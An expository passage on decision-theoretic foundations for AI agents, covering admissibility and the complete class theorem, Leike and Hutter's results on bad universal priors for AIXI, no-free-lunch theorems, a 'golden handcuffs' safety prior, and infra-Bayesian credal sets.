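In the earlier example from *Complete Class*, a coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) dominates (2, 2). Without randomising, (2, 2) would be undominated, although no prior makes it best. It averages 2 under every prior, whereas if the first world has probability p, the other two acts average 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is at least 5.5. With randomising, the admissible procedures are exactly the mixtures of (1, 10) and (10, 1). They all average 5.5 under the prior that gives each world probability one half, so all of them are Bayes for that prior and none is better than another under it.

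A separating boundary may give some worlds zero weight. In the fully finite case, one can always choose a boundary that doesn't, so a procedure is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for a prior that gives every world positive weight. Rougier states the theorem this way. It can fail when there are infinitely many acts, as an example from a reader of *Complete Class* shows. An agent states a probability x that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − x)² if it does and x² if it doesn't. Always answering zero is admissible, because any other answer does worse when the coin lands tails. But an agent that gives heads any positive probability h does best by answering h, so only a prior that rules out heads supports the answer zero.

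When there are infinitely many states, an admissible procedure may not be optimal under any prior, as Duanmu and Roy explain. For example, the usual estimate of a single mean is the measurement itself. Under any normal prior centred on zero, the best estimate shrinks the measurement somewhat. The shrinkage fades away as the prior spreads out, but no prior makes it best to leave the measurement unchanged. The usual estimator of ten means is a limit of Bayes procedures in the same way, but it is dominated, so being such a limit does not guarantee admissibility either.

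Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, restore the connection by allowing priors to contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Roughly, they prove that a procedure is admissible if and only if it is Bayes, among ordinary procedures, for a prior that gives every state at least infinitesimal weight. For every admissible procedure to have such a prior, the agent must again be able to mix procedures. In the coin problem, let heads have an infinitesimal probability ε. Answering zero has an expected loss of ε, and answering x has an expected loss of ε + x(x − 2ε), which is larger for every ordinary positive x. Answering ε would have a lower expected loss than answering zero, but it is not allowed because ε is not an ordinary number.

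### An argument that helps the agent

The researcher Abram Demski, who wrote *Complete Class*, considers the theorem a better foundation for probabilistic reasoning than the more familiar arguments from exploitation. The best known of these is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. Someone who will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry, pays $120 for a certain $100. A money pump similarly guarantees a loss for an agent whose preferences are circular.

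Demski objects that these arguments rely on imaginary transactions. They equate belief with willingness to bet, but an agent that only cares about results has no reason to arrange its decisions around bets that nobody is offering. The complete class argument concerns the decision the agent actually faces. If the agent is about to take (2, 2), a coin toss would give it more on average whichever world it is in. That better option is enough to show that the agent has chosen badly, even if nobody exploits it.

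An argument for using probabilities should not assume them, so Demski tries to remove them. For instance, instead of giving a faulty thermometer a probability of error, one can count "zero degrees with a reading of one" and "zero degrees with a reading of zero" as two different worlds. Randomising is harder to remove because the proof depends on it. Demski sketches a version in which the coins are part of the world and the agent observes how they land.

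Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that the theorem shows only that a prior can rationalise an admissible choice afterwards, not that the agent used a prior to reach it. The example was Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between two parties. Its outcome is always undominated, and one can later find weights on the two parties' interests that the outcome maximises, but the rule does not start from those weights. Demski said he basically agreed. The criticism weakens the theorem as an argument for building agents with explicit priors. It has little effect on the view that any undominated procedure will do, because that view does not depend on how the agent reached its choice.

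Another reader observed that the theory doesn't help in choosing the weights. Demski replied elsewhere in the discussion that choosing them requires further considerations, such as a preference for spreading a prior widely.

Demski himself raised a more serious doubt, which he attributed to a colleague, on the grounds that arguments from domination may fail when the agent has some control over the columns. He mentioned bargaining, where an agent may do better by refusing some offers that would improve its position. In the ultimatum game, a responder that accepts any positive amount does better, offer by offer, than one that rejects insulting offers. But proposers who know that a responder accepts any positive amount will offer it very little. The dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is open to the same doubt. The claim that nobody has a reason to keep a dominated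 procedure assumes that the choice of procedure doesn't affect which column the agent ends up in.

### Every policy is undominated

Using whole problems as the columns avoids this difficulty, because a prediction is then part of the problem. It also makes the list of columns much longer, and a rival cannot dominate a procedure that does better than it in even one column.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises its expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favour. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

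In this framework, an agent acts at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite.

Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy dominates it and so earns strictly more than π in at least one environment. The two policies must therefore act differently at some point where future rewards still count. Take the earliest history that both policies could produce and after which they differ in this way, and let k be the step at which they differ.

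We can now build a new environment that returns the observations and rewards of that history up to step k, whatever the agent does. Both policies act as they did before, so they reach step k with the same history. If the agent takes π's action at step k, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on; otherwise, it receives 0 at every step.

In this environment π earns more than its rival. For example, if each step counts half as much as the one before and the policies first differ at step 3, the difference is a quarter of the largest possible total. This contradicts the assumption that the rival dominates π, because a dominating policy must do at least as well as π in every environment.

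A computer can run the new environment even if no computer could run π, because the environment needs only a finite list of past observations and rewards and one favoured action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". For any policy and any rival, there is a buddy environment that prevents the rival from dominating the policy. These environments are the friendly counterpart of Fallenstein's evil problems.

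An agent that repeats a single action forever, whatever it observes, is therefore undominated, just as AIXI is. Excluding unfair problems does not change this, because a buddy environment counts as fair: it gives the same rewards to any two agents that act the same.

A designer could reply that the class is far too large, and that no real environment hands out endless reward for one arbitrary action. Admissibility does exclude procedures when the class is small. The James–Stein result is possible because the columns there are the possible values of the ten means, all with the same loss, and none of them rewards reporting the raw measurements. But restricting the class to finite environments is not enough. Leike and Hutter note that their environment needs only finitely many internal states, so every policy would still be undominated. To make admissibility exclude anything, the designer has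 to rule out most buddy environments, which takes a judgement about which environments matter. The main attraction of the view was that it avoided such judgements.

### When randomising changes the payoffs

The theorem that links undominated procedures to priors may also fail when the environment predicts the agent. Its proof needs the achievable points to form a convex set, which they do because a mixture's expected payoff is the weighted average of the expected payoffs of its parts. Duanmu and Roy derive this averaging property from Wald's set-up, in which the state does not depend on the procedure. If the environment can read the agent's probabilities, the state may depend on them, and the property may not hold.

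A procedure can be undominated even though no prior makes it best, as an invented example shows. Take Demski's three acts, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and add a predictor that inspects the agent's code beforehand and pays nothing to an agent that randomises. Every genuine mixture is now worth (0, 0), so tossing a coin between the last two acts no longer dominates (2, 2). Neither of those acts dominates it alone, so (2, 2) is undominated. But for every prior, one of them averages at least 5.5, compared with 2 for (2, 2).

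When randomising is not allowed, a procedure that is Bayes for a prior with positive weight on every world is still undominated, because the proof of that half of the theorem did not involve randomising. But the other half fails, since an undominated procedure may not be Bayes for any prior. So the argument that criticising an undominated procedure is only disagreeing with somebody's prior fails too.

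An agent could sensibly choose (2, 2) for either of two reasons, without having any prior that recommends it. It guarantees 2, while the other pure acts guarantee only 1, and its largest regret is 8, while theirs is 9.

The predictor might seem unfair, since it can pay two agents differently for the same act if one of them tossed a coin first. Whether it is unfair depends on whether an agent's probabilities count as part of what it does. A mixture of procedures can also earn more or less than the average of its parts when the environment does not penalize randomness. In the earlier problem where Omega puts $100 in the box that a simulated agent leaves behind, always picking left and always picking right both win nothing, while a fair coin toss between them wins half the time.

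In the invented example, the designer can avoid the predictor's penalty by tossing the coin before writing the program, then building an agent that takes (1, 10) or (10, 1) without randomising. Before the toss, the designer expects 5.5 in each world, which is better than the 2 in each from (2, 2). So (2, 2) is dominated for the designer, who can still randomise, but not for the finished agent, which would lose everything by randomising.

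## The view that average performance under a prior should decide

An agent that repeats one action forever is undominated, so a designer who wants to reject it needs a way to rank procedures that do better on different problems. Averaging each procedure's payoffs under a prior gives it a single number, which lets the designer compare any two.

Averaging also weights evil problems by how likely they are. On its evil problem, the proof-searching agent gets $1,000 less than a rule that always takes action 2. Suppose the designer gives that problem a probability of 1 per cent, gives 10 per cent to problems where action 1 provably pays $1,000 more, and expects the two procedures to tie on everything else. The proof-searching agent then averages $90 more than the rule, because it gains an average of $100 from the problems where action 1 pays more and loses an average of $10 from the evil problem.

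The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. If the evil problem cost the agent $1,000,000, a 1 per cent chance of meeting it would cost $10,000 on average, and the simple rule would have the higher average. Theorists of AI agents usually scale every payoff to between 0 and 1, so a problem with a probability of one in a million can change a procedure's average by at most a millionth.

### When all problems are equally likely

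A designer with no idea which problems to expect might weight them all equally. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every prediction procedure then has the same average performance.

Suppose a program has seen the bits 1 and 1 and must predict the next two. It learns the third bit before it guesses the fourth. The table shows how many guesses each rule gets right for each possible continuation. The last column uses a prior that assigns higher probability to runs: 0.6 to 11, 0.2 to 00, and 0.1 each to 10 and 01.

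| Rule | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | Average, equal weights | Average, runs likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Copy the last bit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Guess the opposite of the last bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, every rule averages one correct guess out of two, because half of the sequences that match what the program has seen so far continue with 0 and half with 1. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a general version by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a function gives one of k labels to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Exactly one in k of those functions gives an unseen input any particular label.

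David Wolpert proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1996. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), he showed that every learning method correctly classifies an average of 50 per cent of unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems. Wolpert and William Macready published similar theorems in 1997 for search methods, which look for the best of many options.

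Equal weights amount to a firm belief that past observations carry no information about future ones, though they may look like an admission of ignorance. A statistician who starts with them will give each label the same probability at the next unseen input, even after watching a pattern hold a million times. The last two columns of the table have the same rules and sequences and differ only in the prior, so the prior alone determines how the rules rank.

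### Real problems are not uniform

Goldblum and colleagues reply that nobody faces problems drawn with equal weights. A uniform distribution puts almost all its weight on noise. They measure how compressible a string is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. At most one string of bits in 512 can be printed by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

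To show that real data are different, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard datasets. A classifier that does better than guessing can give short codes to the labels it considers likely. On most of the datasets, the codes and the compressed network together took much less space than a plain list of the labels. This would almost never happen with random labels. They also fed tabular data on advertising clicks and airline delays into networks designed for images, and could still prove that the networks would do well on new examples. They conclude that one flexible model with a preference for simple answers can handle very different kinds of problem.

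Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the finding, but ask what it can justify. Experience with past datasets supports a prior only if future datasets resemble them, and assuming that they will is itself a prediction. If each past problem counts as one data point, the counting argument applies again, this time to whole problems instead of the data within them.

They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives each day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gets those right. If the population began with all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these creatures survives a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, functions like "return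 the input" must have been unusually common at the start.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the uniform prior poorly describes the data people have met so far. Anyone who uses that evidence to choose a prior for new problems already relies on an earlier prior, under which new problems tend to be like old ones. Few designers would reject that assumption, but it is far too general to determine exact weights for every problem an agent could face.

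### Legg–Hutter intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a set of exact weights in 2007. They wanted to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took the range to be all computable ones. Their score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over the environments ν. V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight w(ν) is usually 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs twenty bits gets about one millionth. The score is therefore an average payoff under a prior that favours simple environments.

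AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats the world as a mixture of all environments, weighted by the prior. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the environments that made the observation more likely, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, which uses the same kind of prior to predict sequences.

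No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter point out that a computable policy can score arbitrarily close to it, because the policy could store AIXI's first moves in a table and ignore the later ones, which barely affect the score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives zero reward and another that always gives the maximum.

The theory still has influential supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes it as well understood in theory. Critics object mainly to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for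 simple hypotheses, as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

A more technical problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary computer, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability under the simplicity prior is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it ignores that 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This second computer can still run every program, so it is also a universal machine, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

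The choice of universal machine matters less for prediction than for action. The probabilities that any two universal machines give to a string differ by at most a constant factor, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how specialists state only theorems that hold for every choice of machine. On a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's mistakes only by a constant, although that constant may be enormous. Leike and Hutter showed that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI. A predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of what it did.

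### The indifference prior

A universal prior gives some positive weight to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter constructed two such priors that do not lead to sensible behaviour, so this property alone does not guarantee it.

The indifference prior makes all actions equally good. Suppose only the agent's first m steps count, and it has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior comes from an ordinary universal machine modified to read the first m bits of its program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment.

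With m = 2, for instance, if an agent plays 1 and then 0, the four possible keys turn its actions into 10, 11, 00 and 01. If it plays 0 and then 0, the keys produce the same four sequences in another order. Because the prior gives every key the same weight, the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

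This prior is easy to dismiss as contrived because its key must be as long as the agent's life. If the agent lives longer than the machine's builder planned, its actions after that point matter again.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy π the builder chooses, as long as the expected reward from following π is not too close to zero. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is universal.

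If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that any departure from π leads to hell. An agent that departs can then expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or about 0.0099, even if its expected reward under the ordinary mixture is the maximum. If the agent expects 0.3 from following π, it stays with π.

Experience does not change these odds, because the strict environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to each observation while the agent follows π. The agent could distinguish them only by deviating from π, which it never does.

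Leike and Hutter apply this to a simple prediction task, in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so it may learn to foresee its mistakes. It still makes them because giving the correct answer would mean departing from the policy.

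The threat does not work on every agent. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at the prediction task, because the prospect of hell later does not affect its choices. The result also fails in a class of environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, provided that it looks further and further ahead.

### What the bad priors do to the score

A dogmatic prior can give AIXI almost any Legg–Hutter score. For example, some computable policies score close to the minimum under an ordinary prior. An AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about one of these policies also scores close to the minimum under the ordinary prior, even though it is optimal under its own.

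Changing the measure instead of the agent has the same effect. Suppose ordinary AIXI's first move is action 1, and 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward after that move and the maximum reward forever after any other. Every policy that opens with action 1, including AIXI, then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that opens with a different action scores at least 0.999.

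Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable universal prior. Since Pareto optimality also excludes no policy here, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality property that was both non-trivial and independent of the prior. They recommended treating AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

A defender of averaging can accept all of this. Someone who believed at odds of 100 to 1 that a departure would lead to hell would be right not to depart, so the dogmatic agent reasons correctly. Its prior looks wrong, but averaging was never supposed to give good results under a bad prior. This defence is sound, but it gives up a hope that made AIXI attractive, that a prior broad enough to include everything would spare the designer from judging which environments matter.

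### The search for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to allow only priors from natural universal machines. Müller (2010) tried to define "natural" without appealing to taste. He proposed that contrived machines are hard for other machines to imitate. The ordinary computer needs about a million bits to imitate the computer with the million coin tosses built in, while that computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1.

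Müller defined a random walk among universal machines. It starts at any universal machine, which receives a random bit and then acts like a machine with that bit built in. That machine receives another random bit, and so on, with the walk staying among universal machines. If the walk spent a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights, and contrived machines would get very little weight.

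Müller proved that the shares never settle. He constructed an infinite chain of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain, so the walk may enter the chain and never leave. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also gave a more general argument. Any computable renaming of the output strings, such as swapping every 0 and 1, can be applied to all universal machines at once. This produces the same collection of machines and leaves unchanged how easily they imitate one another, so a string and its renamed version must get the same probability. Suitable renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, so no string could have a positive probability. Müller expects every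 similar attempt to fail for this reason. Some restricted collections of machines do have settled shares, but renaming the outputs of such a collection gives another that is just as good.

One could instead fix a reference machine and accept only machines that it can imitate, and that can imitate it, with few extra bits. For their two examples, Leike and Hutter calculated that a machine with the indifference prior needs m extra bits to imitate the reference machine, while a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only seven. The test therefore excludes the indifference prior when the agent's life is long. For the reference machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the policy and the reference machine, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. So the test works worst against simple dogmas. It also leaves open which machine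 should be the reference.

A designer who averages over the universal machines instead of choosing one still has to choose their weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a prior on the machines and mixes their predictions. It proves that the result is always a prior that some single universal machine would have given.

### Priors based on evidence

Young's construction shows how evidence can improve a prior. Training the prior on a dataset has the same effect as replacing the universal machine with one better suited to that dataset. If the prior gives the true source of the data a weight of 1/1,024, the total extra loss from not knowing the source is less than ten bits, however large the dataset grows. A designer could start with a fairly arbitrary machine, train on a lot of data and use the result as the agent's prior.

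Ebtekar and colleagues take a similar approach. They measure a program's length on a machine with access to everything the learner already has, such as stored files and the web, rather than seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. Müller's coin tosses then get a high probability if the learner has them on file and a tiny one otherwise. Under this prior, a rival can predict much better than the learner only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, a program containing next year's sports results could predict them much better than the learner, but nobody can write that program this year.

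This is probably the best answer to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary, but it concerns prediction. The theorem compares two predictors on the same data, whereas two agents that act differently see different data, and a dogmatic agent never sees the data that would correct it. Records of other agents departing from its policy unharmed would help, unless the prior also gives weight to environments that punish only this agent. Whether an agent can escape a bad prior by exploring is a separate question.

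A prior can also leave out environments the agent might face. AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that a world containing a second AIXI may therefore fall outside that class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI also assumes it acts on the world from outside, where nothing in the world can overwrite its policy.

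*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) faces a related difficulty. It introduces a universal agent that predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. The paper's guarantees hold only if the agent's prior gives some weight to the true distribution of those rewards, but that distribution depends on the agent's actions, which depend on its prior. Kim and Lee can meet the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

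### When hypotheses stop predicting

Even a fixed prior may not settle the ranking. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of what comes next then add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that reading it as ignorance is just as natural. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one. They examine judging each policy by how it performs under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

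If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings agree, because the worst that can follow the end of the predictions is a reward of zero forever. Otherwise, they can disagree about which policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because the worst that can follow is the lowest possible reward, which is 1, at every step.

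### A distorted prior by design

A prior that holds an agent back can also be useful. To keep an agent from discovering harmful new ways of earning reward, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give it a prior under which a reward can be as low as some large negative number, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new.

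Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step and sees an untried scheme that would pay 1. If it assigns a 1 per cent chance to a reward of −100 instead, the scheme has an expected reward of −0.01, and the agent does not try it. If the worst possible reward were 0, the scheme would have an expected reward of 0.99, and the agent would try it.

Trusted mentors, either people or other AI systems, do the exploring. They take over at random moments that become rarer with time, and whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event that no mentor has caused before, though this doesn't rule out kinds of harm that a mentor has already caused.

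The agent maximises its average reward under a prior that its designers know is false, since no reward of −100 exists. Judged by the designers' own prior, it will sometimes pass up a scheme that would yield more reward. They accept this because the reward is an imperfect measure of what they want, and a scheme that yields more of it may do harm that the reward doesn't reflect. A designer who judges agents by average performance therefore need not give the agent their own prior.

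## The view that the guaranteed result should be as good as possible

Averaging requires the designer to say how likely each problem is. A designer who knows only which problems are possible can still compare the results that procedures guarantee. In the table of four procedures, maximin picks B, which guarantees 3.

### A game against Nature

Wald's game between Nature and the statistician is zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. If both players may randomise, then by the minimax theorem the best average payoff the statistician can guarantee without knowing Nature's strategy equals the best the statistician can get when that strategy is known but Nature has picked the most harmful one. This payoff is called the value of the game.

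In the table, the value is 3, because B guarantees 3 and Nature can always choose the second problem, where no procedure earns more. So B also has the best average for someone certain of facing the second problem, which counts against maximin when nobody has reason to be that certain. A designer who gives the first problem a probability above one in six gets a better average from A or C.

The pessimism is easier to defend when something chooses the problem to hurt the agent. For example, when Omega puts $100 in the box that its simulation of the agent leaves behind, tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of $50. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the more ordinary example of an AI system that manages investments while other traders study its past behaviour to profit from it. A prior based on those traders' past behaviour may be out of date as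 soon as they respond.

Weather and traffic have no motive to harm the agent. Kosoy (2024) accepts this in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* and treats the opponent as a mathematical device for representing caution. The caution applies only to uncertainty that the agent cannot express as a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent often knows something about the odds without knowing them exactly. A credal set, or set of probability distributions, can represent this knowledge. It must be closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For each policy, the agent works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

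choose π to maximise min E_P[U(π)], where the minimum runs over the distributions P in the set.

Suppose a bet pays 10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6. The bet's guaranteed expectation is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the agent prefers a sure 4 to the bet. Someone who used the single estimate 0.45 would value the bet at 4.5 and take it. On average, the bet pays 1 less than the sure 4 if the chance of red is really 0.3, and 2 more if it is really 0.6.

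Now add a bet that pays 10 on black, the only other colour. The chance of black is between 0.4 and 0.7, so this bet guarantees an expected payoff of 4. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets expects 5 whatever the chance q of red, because half of 10q plus half of 10(1 − q) is always 5. The coin toss beats the sure 4, although neither bet does so alone. For an agent with a single distribution, randomising never helps in this way.

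People seem to treat vague odds differently from known ones. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 if they name the right colour less when the ball comes from the second urn. No prior can explain this, because the chances of red and black add up to 1 in both urns, so the two bets on each urn must together be worth $100. If an agent puts the chance of red in the second urn between 0.4 and 0.6 and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff, each bet on that urn is worth $40 and each bet on the first is worth $50.

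Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the maximin rule follows from axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Pathak call these axioms natural in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The standard axioms for expected utility require that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's payoff is certain. They add that an agent indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For instance, a bet on red or on black in Ellsberg's second urn is worth $40, but a coin toss between the two bets is worth $50. Gilboa argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014) that being rational does not require being Bayesian.

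The axioms don't determine which credal set an agent should have. If the set allows any chance of red from 0 to 1, the bet on red guarantees nothing, and if it contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary averaging. A designer who avoids choosing a prior must still decide how much to rule out.

### Worlds too large to model

Alignment research uses credal sets mainly in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. The theory is meant for agents that cannot satisfy realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly.

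Realizability fails for an agent that is smaller than its world. The agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and a full model of the world would, because the world contains the agent along with everything else. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy added that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, since it might consult the prediction and do the opposite.

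An approximate model is sometimes good enough. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, its estimate settles near one half, which is reasonable. But suppose one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next eight flips are tails. After the eight tails, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are heads, and each run of mistakes is longer than the previous one.

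A mistake about one part of the world can also spoil what an agent learns about another, as Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Suppose that in a sequence of bits, the even-numbered bits are 0 nine times in ten and the odd-numbered bits are always 1. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. The first is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The second treats the even bits as fair coin tosses and gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. After 200 bits with the expected frequencies, the data favour the second hypothesis by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The agent has all but discarded its correct belief about the even bits because that belief was part of a hypothesis that was wrong about the odd ones.

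An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that the even-numbered bits are 0 nine times in ten and leave the odd-numbered bits unconstrained. It is a credal set containing every distribution that fits this description, including the true one, so no pattern in the odd-numbered bits can be evidence against it.

Bayesian agents with broad priors sometimes manage without this device. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which implies that Solomonoff induction learns that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, even if no computer could produce the odd-numbered bits. They left open whether it also succeeds when the even-numbered bits are only usually 0.

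An infra-Bayesian agent can still have a prior, but over credal sets instead of single distributions. It finds a policy's worst expected utility within each set, then averages these values using the prior's weights. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6 and that it is between 0.6 and 0.8. The bet on red has a worst expected utility of 3 under the first and 6 under the second. The average is 4.5, so the agent now prefers the bet to a sure 4. Averaging the endpoints of the two intervals gives a single interval from 0.45 to 0.7, which leads to the same result.

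One complaint about maximin is that it is paranoid. An agent that planned for every conceivable disaster might do nothing at all, since it could always have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. On this account, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. The reply works as long as the agent has such a hypothesis.

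### What the guarantees say

If the true environment is in one of the agent's credal sets, a policy's expected utility is at least as high as its worst expected utility in that set. The agent doesn't know at first which of its hypotheses are true, so the theorems concern how quickly it learns to do as well as if it had known.

Most of them concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees what happens. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is then

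R = T · V* − (the agent's expected total reward).

Unlike the regret in the table of procedures, this is measured against the best guarantee instead of the best possible result.

A learning agent may still do much better than its most pessimistic hypothesis guarantees. Suppose that in every round it can take a sure 4 or bet on red, and the chance of red always stays between 0.5 and 0.6. The hypothesis that the chance stays in this range guarantees an average of 5 per round. The looser hypothesis that it stays between 0.3 and 0.6 is also true, but guarantees only the sure 4. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under all its hypotheses must earn at least roughly the highest amount that any true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 5 per round.

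Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives the example of a system that sets a city's traffic lights. The average number of leisure trips from one neighbourhood is steady, so the system can learn it. The split of those trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, so the hypotheses don't specify it. The system learns to do about as well as the best fixed timings would under the worst split.

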